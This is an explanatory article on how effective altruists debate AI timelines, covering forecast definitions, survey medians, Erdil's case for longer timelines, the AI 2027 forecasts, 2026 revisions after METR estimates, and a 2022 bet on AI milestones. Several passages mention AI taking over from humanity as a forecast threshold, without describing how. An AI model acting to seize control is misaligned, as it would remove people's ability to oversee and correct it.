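# Short and long AI timelines in effective altruism: how the disagreement shapes the movement

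## What are AI timelines, and why do they matter to effective altruists?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them through donations, careers and research. It first focused on global poverty. As a graduate student, the philosopher Toby Ord realised how much he could help people in the poorest countries by giving away much of his income over his career. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to help others do the same. More than 10,000 people have since joined, according to *Broad Timelines*, Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought on how to plan when nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, advises people on which careers do the most good. In 2011 the two organisations set up an umbrella body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the vote on what to call it gave the movement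 its name.

Effective altruists call the broad problems they work on cause areas. The main ones are global health and development, animal welfare (especially factory farming), and risks to humanity's survival, including pandemics and AI. Much of their debate takes place publicly on the EA Forum, and some on LessWrong, a separate site for discussing clear reasoning, where many users took an early interest in advanced AI. The two communities overlap heavily.

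### What the forecasts are about

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a particular threshold. People often don't say which threshold they mean, so two people can disagree about dates while having different events in mind. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Ord counts this among the most common mistakes in the field.

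The threshold people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems already qualify, but Ord would set the bar higher, though he grants that the point is debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for walking into it, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered. The concept is therefore less useful now than it was when AGI was further away.

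Ord therefore prefers a later and larger threshold, which is transformative AI, or AI powerful enough to change civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress. These could arrive years apart, and each would be hard to confirm at the time. With a more exact threshold, the forecast can depend on a few unusual cases. For example, several forecasters have estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely, but people might keep the last few of those jobs for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

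The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, divides AI progress into stages. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as the point where a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later stage is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's entire human research staff. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which at least equals the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, adds other kinds of events that people count down to: a visible effect on the physical world, the point when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, an open takeover by AI, and human extinction. Someone who expects the first of these events in 2028 may think human extinction will never happen.

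### How to read a forecast

Careful AI forecasters spread their predictions over many years, as a probability distribution, rather than choosing a single year. On a graph of the distribution, the area under the curve between two years is the chance that AI crosses the threshold in that period. Three figures usually describe the distribution. The mode is the most likely year, where the curve peaks. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance to the year by which that chance reaches 90%. This leaves a 10% chance that AI arrives before the interval and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never.

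Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and is among the best-known people with short timelines, publishes his full probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The distribution peaks in 2028. Ord uses it as his main example and reads off from it the chance that such AI will arrive in each American presidential term. These are Ord's figures in date order, with a running total.

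| By | Chance that the AI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
| 2028, the peak | 27% |
| January 2029, end of the current presidential term | 28% |
| 2030, the median | 50% |
| January 2033, end of the next term | 63% |
| January 2037, end of the term after that | 76% |
| Some year after 2050 | 90% |

Kokotajlo's probability curve peaks early, yet he thought it unlikely that the AI would exist by then. The curve rises steeply and then falls slowly, so most of the probability comes after the peak. The years from 2027 to 2030 hold 40% of the probability, and the next 40% is spread over more than twenty years.

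Suppose a journalist asks Kokotajlo for a number and he gives his median, which in 2026 was four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "between three and five years". But even the full presidential term from January 2029 to January 2033, a longer period, holds only 35% of the probability, so a listener who planned on three to five years would be wrong about two times in three, even if every figure in the table were exactly right. The listener also would not learn of the 10% chance that the AI arrives within a year or the 24% chance that it takes until 2037 or later, and people would prepare quite differently for those two cases. Ord suggests saying instead that we have no idea, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms from now. He admits that this understates how much information the curve contains, but still thinks it far better than "four years". He uses the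 term "broad timelines" for holding a spread of this kind and taking both ends of it seriously.

The best-known forecast in the field has often been reduced to a single date in this way. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. Its writers considered 2027 the most likely year at the time of publication, but their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added that November to prevent misunderstandings. According to Ord, many media outlets had treated the illustrative scenario as a sharp prediction. When news stories then covered the group's revised dates, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in the reporting and went back over what they had and had not believed.

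The table is also old by the standards of the subject. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Less than three months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported much shorter ones, after METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. The project members' estimates of the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 now ranged from 35% to 65%. The distribution that Ord reproduced put that chance somewhere between 10% and 27%.

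Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this jump by pointing out that METR studied the automation of AI research. Whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that outdoes experts in every other field is a separate question. People with long timelines usually contest this second step, because progress in other fields may have to wait for data that nobody has yet collected. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, but Ord is slightly inconsistent about it. He introduces Kokotajlo's curve as a forecast of expert-level AI and a few pages later uses it to give the chances of "transformative AI".

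### What counts as short

The number of years people mean by "short" and "long" timelines has changed over time. The clearest account of this change comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. She published the essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, on 1 April 2025 (Toner, 2025).

Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Toner recalls, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. Because preparation might take decades, they wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and security at AI companies. People with long timelines saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years or so, so they thought everyone should address the problems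 of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Even the short-timelines position was bold at the time, and Toner cites a 2016 post in which 8,500 words went to defending the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

By 2025 both camps' timelines had shortened. Short now meant something like two to five years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January of that year that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Long often meant 10 to 20 years. Ord's example is the forecaster Ege Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. An estimate of about fifteen years, which counted as short in 2015, now counts as long. The practical disagreement, which used to be about whether to prepare at all, has changed as well. Someone who expects human-level AI in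 the late 2030s can hardly call preparation premature, and Toner writes in her subtitle that the prospect of reaching it in that decade "should be jarring".

This history describes a small group of people. When somebody shared the essay on the EA Forum, in a thread titled *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, one reader replied that long timelines had shortened only among the people Toner knows in tech circles. Two months earlier, the reader wrote, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". One room is little evidence about physicists in general, but the caveat is fair. "Short" and "long" are also relative to this group, so someone with long timelines in this debate may still expect advanced AI decades before most scientists in other fields do.

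The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines are still changing. In November 2026 Mowshowitz disagreed with the AI Futures Project because he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not. His was the longer timeline in that exchange, but a few years earlier hardly anyone would have had a shorter one. The labels are safe to use only with a number attached, and preferably the year the person gave it.

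### Why the date matters

Effective altruists try to choose causes and careers by expected impact, which is the good an option would do if it worked multiplied by the chance that it works. AI timelines affect that chance. A project that would do an amount of good V, but only if it pays off before AI overturns the conditions it depends on, has an expected value of V × (1 − p), where p is the chance that AI overturns them first. For a plan that starts to pay off in January 2033, such as a doctorate followed by a few years of work, the table above gives a p of 63%, so the plan keeps 37% of its value. For someone who puts p at 15%, it keeps 85%. These two people could agree about everything else and still give a student opposite advice.

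The calculation is crude, because some work stays useful after AI arrives and some becomes more useful, but it explains why Ord treats transformative AI as the deadline that matters for planning. That deadline also matters to people who don't work on AI. A mosquito net protects a child this year, but the benefit of a school programme comes largely as higher wages decades later. A donor who expects AI to transform the economy before then has to consider how it might affect those wages.

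Still, when advanced AI will arrive, how dangerous it will be, and how much of the movement's money and effort it deserves are separate questions, and a person's answer to one is a poor guide to their answers to the others. As Forethought's essay observes, both AI enthusiasts and people who fear that AI will end humanity often talk about short timelines, though the two groups agree on little else. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, later than most forecasts in his circle, yet he wants a moratorium on building superintelligence. In the interview with Wiblin, he estimates that even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths.

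Whether AI should be a priority depends on more than how near and how dangerous it is. Effective altruists usually ask of a cause how large the problem is, how much of it extra resources could solve, and how many people already work on it. A donor might think AI is both near and dangerous and still give to malaria prevention, having found nothing in AI safety that another thousand pounds would improve. The people Toner remembers as having short timelines thought AI might be 20 years away, and gave that as their reason to start immediately.

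Governments and researchers would be less prepared for advanced AI if it came early, which is a reason to think an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one. But a person can reject this argument without changing their forecast of when AI will arrive.

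## How far apart are the estimates, and why do informed people still disagree?

In surveys from 2026, the median predicted year for AGI ranges from 2033 among people who work on AI safety to 2050 among a broader panel of experts. Some of that gap is real disagreement about how AI will develop, and some comes from differences in who answered and how the surveys defined AGI.

### What the surveys found

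In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people who were about to attend its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields. It asked for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance, defining AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted it. Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 2033, half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and nobody chose a year later than 2045. Forty-eight of them also gave the year by which they thought AGI was 25% likely, and the median was 2030.

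Ordinary users of the EA Forum expect AGI slightly later. In polls that one user ran there, the median answer was 2035 for AGI and between 2038 and 2039 for a singularity, meaning runaway technological progress. LessWrong users answered 2030 and 2040, so they expected AGI sooner but a longer wait between AGI and the singularity. These are small samples of people who chose to vote, and a companion poll on whether to slow AI down drew only 39 votes.

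A much broader group gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also surveys superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May of that year, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes before 2100.

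| Who answered | What AI had to be able to do | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| 59 Summit attendees, February 2026 | Over 90% of 2025's jobs, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| EA Forum users, small poll | AGI | 2035 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Outperform a top-10% professional on 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
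| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

A median does not show how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. The Summit results show only the disagreement. Half of the attendees' medians fell within five years of one another, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Two people with the same median may therefore be far less certain than their agreement suggests.

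### Who answers, and what the question counts

Some readers of the Summit survey objected that its sample would lean toward short timelines whatever the truth was. People who expect AGI to be far off have less reason to think AI safety is urgent, so fewer of them become leaders in the field. People who worry mainly about the harms of existing AI tend to call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

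Suppose well-informed people are evenly split between those who expect AGI around 2033 and those who expect it around 2050, and the early group is four times as likely to go into AI safety. Four in five people in the field would then expect AGI around 2033, so a survey of them would report 2033 as the median. That result would accurately reflect what AI safety leaders think, but it would be misleading as a guide to what everyone else thinks. The organisers warned that their own sample probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously.

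The selection effect is a reason to distrust the Summit median as a summary of expert opinion, but it doesn't show that the median is wrong. The broader groups have recently done worse at predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had underestimated it too. Most of these forecasts concerned benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, so they are only modest evidence about who will be right on AGI.

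Question wording can move the answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers put the automation of every occupation 69 years later than the automation of every task, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Some Summit respondents said they would have given dates one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work, because they expected robotics to cause delays.

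Readers also disagreed about why the Summit answers were so much closer together than the 2023 answers. In 2023, the middle half of the dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120. One reader suggested that asking about 90% of jobs instead of all of them had removed much of the uncertainty. Another thought the surveys had reached different people. The second explanation looks stronger, because the Forecasting Research Institute also used a 90% threshold, left out physical work, and still got a median of 2050.

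The median estimate of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. An unconditional median would fall somewhere in the late 2050s, although combining medians from different questions gives only a rough estimate. The Institute also asked whether most of its panellists would agree that AGI existed, which is slightly different from asking whether it would exist.

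In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic on the EA Forum pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Being certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" is not the same as giving rapid progress a 23% chance. The Institute then corrected the wording of its report, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

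### Erdil's case for about twenty years

The best-known argument for longer timelines in this debate is *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), an April 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI. It explains why Erdil expected the full automation of remote work to take about 20 years. Remote work means jobs that people can do entirely on a computer, so his estimate doesn't depend on robots.

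Erdil starts by asking which trend is supposed to reach full automation in two or three years. No benchmark measures how much of the world's remote work AI can do. Workers' share of American income has moved so slowly that extrapolating it would put full automation a century or more away. Erdil therefore asks when the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what employers worldwide pay for work that people could do remotely.

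If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia had been adding a fairly steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and at that rate it would take 250 years. Erdil thought both figures too extreme and assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. He was thinking of internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s before growth slowed about tenfold after the dotcom crash. He still gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance.

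People with short timelines usually answer that AI progress will speed up because AI will do the research that improves AI. In a software-only singularity, better AI makes better software, which makes still better AI, without many more chips. Erdil doubted this because research is much messier than writing code, and because researchers need computing power and data to test their ideas. Many improvements also seem to work only in very large models, so discovering them takes a lot of computing power. He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, progress would accelerate tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled.

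Erdil also expected AI workers to be expensive. Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at online research that takes many steps. If that advantage keeps shrinking as tasks get broader, AI will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. On his figures for chip prices and investment, the world would have about ten times the computing power of all human brains combined after 20 years. This calculation was one of the ways he arrived at his timeline estimate.

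### The case for automating AI research first

*AI 2027* forecasts the opposite order. AI automates programming at an AI company, then the rest of AI research, and the resulting systems take over work elsewhere. The scenario put everything from full coding automation to superintelligence into a single year. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began.

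The forecasters originally relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of software tasks that an AI completes half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. They extended the trend until it reached the time horizon required for an Automated Coder. They gave weight to a superexponential trend, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Under this assumption, the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in a finite time, and that time is the same whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or a week. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model that focused on this assumption and found little justification for it. Lifland conceded some errors in his reply but defended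 the general approach.

By August 2026 the forecasters had largely moved away from the method. The AI Futures Project listed among the method's "huge weaknesses" that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree about the superexponential trend, which leads to vastly different dates. Lifland had always put his own median later than the model's. The old model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, while he said 2030, and he now thinks his date looks more accurate.

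The method they now prefer uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

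Starting from a lower uplift makes little difference to the forecast. A METR study measured uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because programmers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 puts it in spring 2030. Someone who expects it in the 2040s therefore has to argue that the growth will slow sharply, as Erdil predicted for revenue.

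People who agree on a model can still disagree about timelines. In an AI Futures Project discussion, a colleague of Kokotajlo's considers why Kokotajlo expects an Automated Coder sooner than he or she does. The colleague guesses that the main reason is a "pure vibes-level difference", in that Kokotajlo looks at recent coding agents and feels that they will reach that level in 2027 or 2028, while the colleague feels that it will take longer.

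### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Individual forecasters have changed direction more than once. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks people who have published several estimates using similar definitions. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several of the best-known forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their estimates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised an estimate moved it earlier.

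Coding agents were the main reason some forecasters shortened their timelines in early 2026. On 14 January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the best AI would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record then was about five hours. By early March METR had estimated 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR's estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a similar revision, almost doubling the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. In April Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid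 2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. METR thought any multiple from 1.3 to 3 was plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. Now all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

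The forecasters tried several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid 2028. The earliest came from keeping only the simulations from their existing model that matched METR's estimate. Since that model had just missed badly, this result deserves less trust than the simple trend lines, most of which gave the second half of 2027. The forecasters called their explanation of the miss highly preliminary.

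Others also shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose interviews in 2025 did much to spread the case for slower progress, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these revisions but worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also thinks many of them should have revised their estimates months earlier, since AI companies were already describing the acceleration.

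### Arguments that the evidence has overtaken

In October 2025, many people argued that AI agents could not do substantial work until somebody solved continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, or invented a different kind of system. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that agents became useful within two months without visible progress on either. Larger models and more training made each step reliable enough for long chains of steps to work.

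Recent evidence also counts against the claim that AI could only recombine what it had read. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formal validation could take several years. He had previously given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

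Parts of Erdil's economic argument are also out of date. He observed in 2025 that AI brought in about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, roughly the average person's share of world output, and that this figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out. In the first half of 2026, according to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at an eightfold annual rate, while the world's AI computing power was tripling annually. The price of renting a 2022 Nvidia chip rose by 50% in about six months. Revenue per chip was therefore rising, unless those two companies were taking a rapidly growing share of the chips.

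Their combined revenue reached $100 billion a year by July. To meet the $20 trillion yardstick that Erdil applied to Nvidia, it would have to grow another 200-fold. That would take until early 2029 if revenue kept multiplying by eight each year, or until 2034 if it only doubled annually. Erdil's point that fast growth tends to slow still stands, and the AI Futures Project also assumed that Anthropic's growth would slow. But growth would now have to slow severely for the projected date to return to the 2040s.

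Erdil also expected no substantial acceleration in AI research until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, that expectation was wrong. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because Anthropic made METR redact what *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calls the most compelling evidence.

*AI 2027* has held up better than most forecasts. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace it described. By August, the AI Futures Project estimated 70–90%. The scenario was wrong about some politics, since China had apparently not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project. Lifland and colleagues now think AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate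 is correct. These are the forecasters' own grades, but Todd also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he checked. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### What is still in dispute

Erdil's claim that real research is messier than benchmarks has better evidence now than it did in 2025. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

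Naam argues that these figures undermine the popular forecasts. An extrapolation of METR's trend implied that in September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculates that on OpenAI's own work, the company's agents succeed that often only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so the extrapolated length is 133 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

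Part of the gap may come from how the tasks are timed. METR's human experts see the code for the first time, and Wiblin suggests that someone who knew it well might need only a tenth as long. That could explain a factor of ten, but not one of 133. Naam himself lists possible objections, including that some of the tasks given to agents were impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. METR is also unsure of its measurements. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

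OpenAI's results can support either side. Its agents' success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, but they still failed more than half the time at work that takes a person half a day. In September, OpenAI announced in its first *Research acceleration* report (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still chose what to research and which results to pursue, and OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its measures of code and experiments might suggest.

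The dispute over whether AI can speed up its own software progress has narrowed. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, at a time when the supply of chips was still growing fast. Erdil doubted a much stronger claim, that progress could accelerate tenfold with hardly any new chips, which nobody has observed. Wiblin gives a reason to share that doubt. A researcher told him that some doctoral work in machine learning that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Yet better tools like these had only kept progress roughly steady, because the remaining problems had become harder. A company that automated its whole staff would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments, so a lot depends on whether AI can choose much better experiments than people do.

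The other large uncertainty is how AI will perform in jobs outside AI research. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. By July, when Wiblin reviewed the evidence, AI judges preferred the best model's work to that of experienced professionals more than 95% of the time on short, well-defined tasks. But in a test of month-long office projects with thousands of messy files, the same model completed all the required work only about 3% of the time. An AI manager running a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000.

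Newer models may already do better. Wiblin most wanted to know whether AI was improving faster at messy work or at clean, easily checked work, but no existing test could measure this. If the gap between the two is closing, automated coding could lead fairly quickly to automated office work, as the *AI 2027* forecasters expect. If it is widening, AI companies could automate most of their programming and still be many years from replacing the people who run a café. Wiblin said he would change his mind substantially if the AI-run shops began to make a profit against human competitors.

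## What happened when the two sides bet on it?

In April 2022 a LessWrong user urged the leaders of effective altruism to treat short timelines as an emergency, and two forecasters who expected slower progress offered to bet against the idea. Both had conceded by the end of 2023, but the bet tested a different claim from the one that prompted it.

### The fire alarm

*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) was a reaction to a week of research announcements that included PaLM, a large language model from Google. The author thought it more than 30% likely that AI systems would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years (2025 to 2029). Most of the components of an AI agent that could plan far ahead seemed to exist already, and the author thought researchers might need only about five years to combine them.

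The author wanted effective altruists to switch together to persuading AI experts of the danger and pressing for limits on the use of computing power. The author argued that they need not worry about raising a false alarm, because big changes would be obvious within three years even without a catastrophe.

Many readers objected to the alarm more than to the date. One who had spent time around the movement's leaders pointed out that the post contained no plan, and feared that effective altruists would use up their influence on something with no real chance of working. Another expected governments to respond with poorly targeted bans. Others disputed the forecast. One critic gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, citing surveys of AI researchers in support. The critic doubted that better language models would help in the many fields where data is scarce.

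Another commenter worried about what would happen if parts of the community ended up with very different timelines, and suggested a trade. People with long timelines would work on the short-timeline side's projects for three years. If the world survived, people with short timelines would work on the long-timeline side's projects for the next fifteen. The commenter called this "probably-silly" and doubted that people would give up so much.

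On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by the probability estimate. The author now thought that an alarm was unlikely to produce the calculated, joint effort the problem needed, and that it was unclear whether AI built in this way would rapidly improve itself, the main danger the alarm was meant to warn about.

### The offer

The day before the retraction, Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), two forecasters who later helped to found a company that aims to automate work, had replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They said they were worried that the movement's leaders might try something "hasty and ill-considered". They listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one would occur by the deadline. Anyone who disagreed could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or at 3:1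 in the sceptics' favour with a deadline of 1 January 2030.

The table lists the milestones with the verdicts that Matthew Barnett gave on them a year later.

| Milestone | Barnett's verdict in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A training run that used over 10³⁰ calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion | Computing power per run was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would easily be enough |
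| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% of the competition-level coding problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The sceptics may have relied on an exaggerated idea of how hard this was |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a good prediction |
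| A self-driving Tesla that makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance, since most people drive further in a lifetime |

A bettor breaks even on average when their chance of winning equals their stake divided by the total of both stakes. In the 2026 version each side put up $500, so a taker needed a 50% chance of winning to break even. In the 2030 version the taker put up $1,500 of the $2,000 total and needed a 75% chance. The fire-alarm post had given a probability of only a little over 30%, so its author could turn down both bets without contradicting it.

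The bets were also about AI milestones rather than dangerous AI itself. Suppose someone gave dangerous AI a 30% chance by 2030 and was certain that at least two milestones would come with it. To reach a 75% chance of two milestones overall, they would also need to give them about a 64% chance if AI did not become dangerous, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 is about 0.75. Their decision to bet would therefore depend largely on how well they expected harmless AI to do on tests. Assuming certainty is generous, because the post's author thought an AI could become dangerous through skill at software while self-driving cars still didn't work.

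Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the post had also predicted obvious big changes within three years, and that an even-odds bet on 2026 did challenge that. This is fair, but it doesn't address the 30% estimate. To bet on that, the sceptic would have had to offer long odds. If a believer stakes $100 against a sceptic's $400, the believer expects to gain 0.3 × $400 − 0.7 × $100 = $50. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% also expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400 = $50. Both would have a good reason to accept, and the result would bear on what they disagreed about.

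### Betting as a virtue

Several people in the thread treated the offer as admirable in itself. A moderator put it on LessWrong's front page because they were "very excited about bets on timelines", while the fire-alarm post stayed on its author's personal blog. One critic complained that this gave the sceptics extra attention for a post that contained no arguments. The critic wrote that people who expect slow progress can calmly offer bets, while people who see a meteor coming have better uses for their money. Barnett answered that a bet doesn't have to come with an argument, and that demanding one would discourage people from betting.

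The return was also not very attractive. A winner of the 2030 bet would earn 33% on their stake over nearly eight years, probably less than in an index fund, and might win when money no longer mattered. Barnett and Besiroglu had suggested a series of two-year contracts to make the wait easier.

Only two people took the bets, one for each deadline. A commenter later wondered whether LessWrong users really believed what they said about short timelines. Barnett was also surprised that so few people bet, but he thought most hadn't looked closely enough at the benchmarks to see how weak some of them were. The bets also offered poor returns, so the lack of takers is weak evidence about anyone's sincerity.

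### The concessions

Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50% from the start. He took it because, at 3:1 odds, he would profit on average if that chance was below 75%. Within months, a Google model scored much higher on MATH than earlier models, and he cut his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He also downloaded the problems and found that some were simple enough for ordinary maths software. The previous best score of 6.9%, which had made the test look very hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a much weaker model than the best available.

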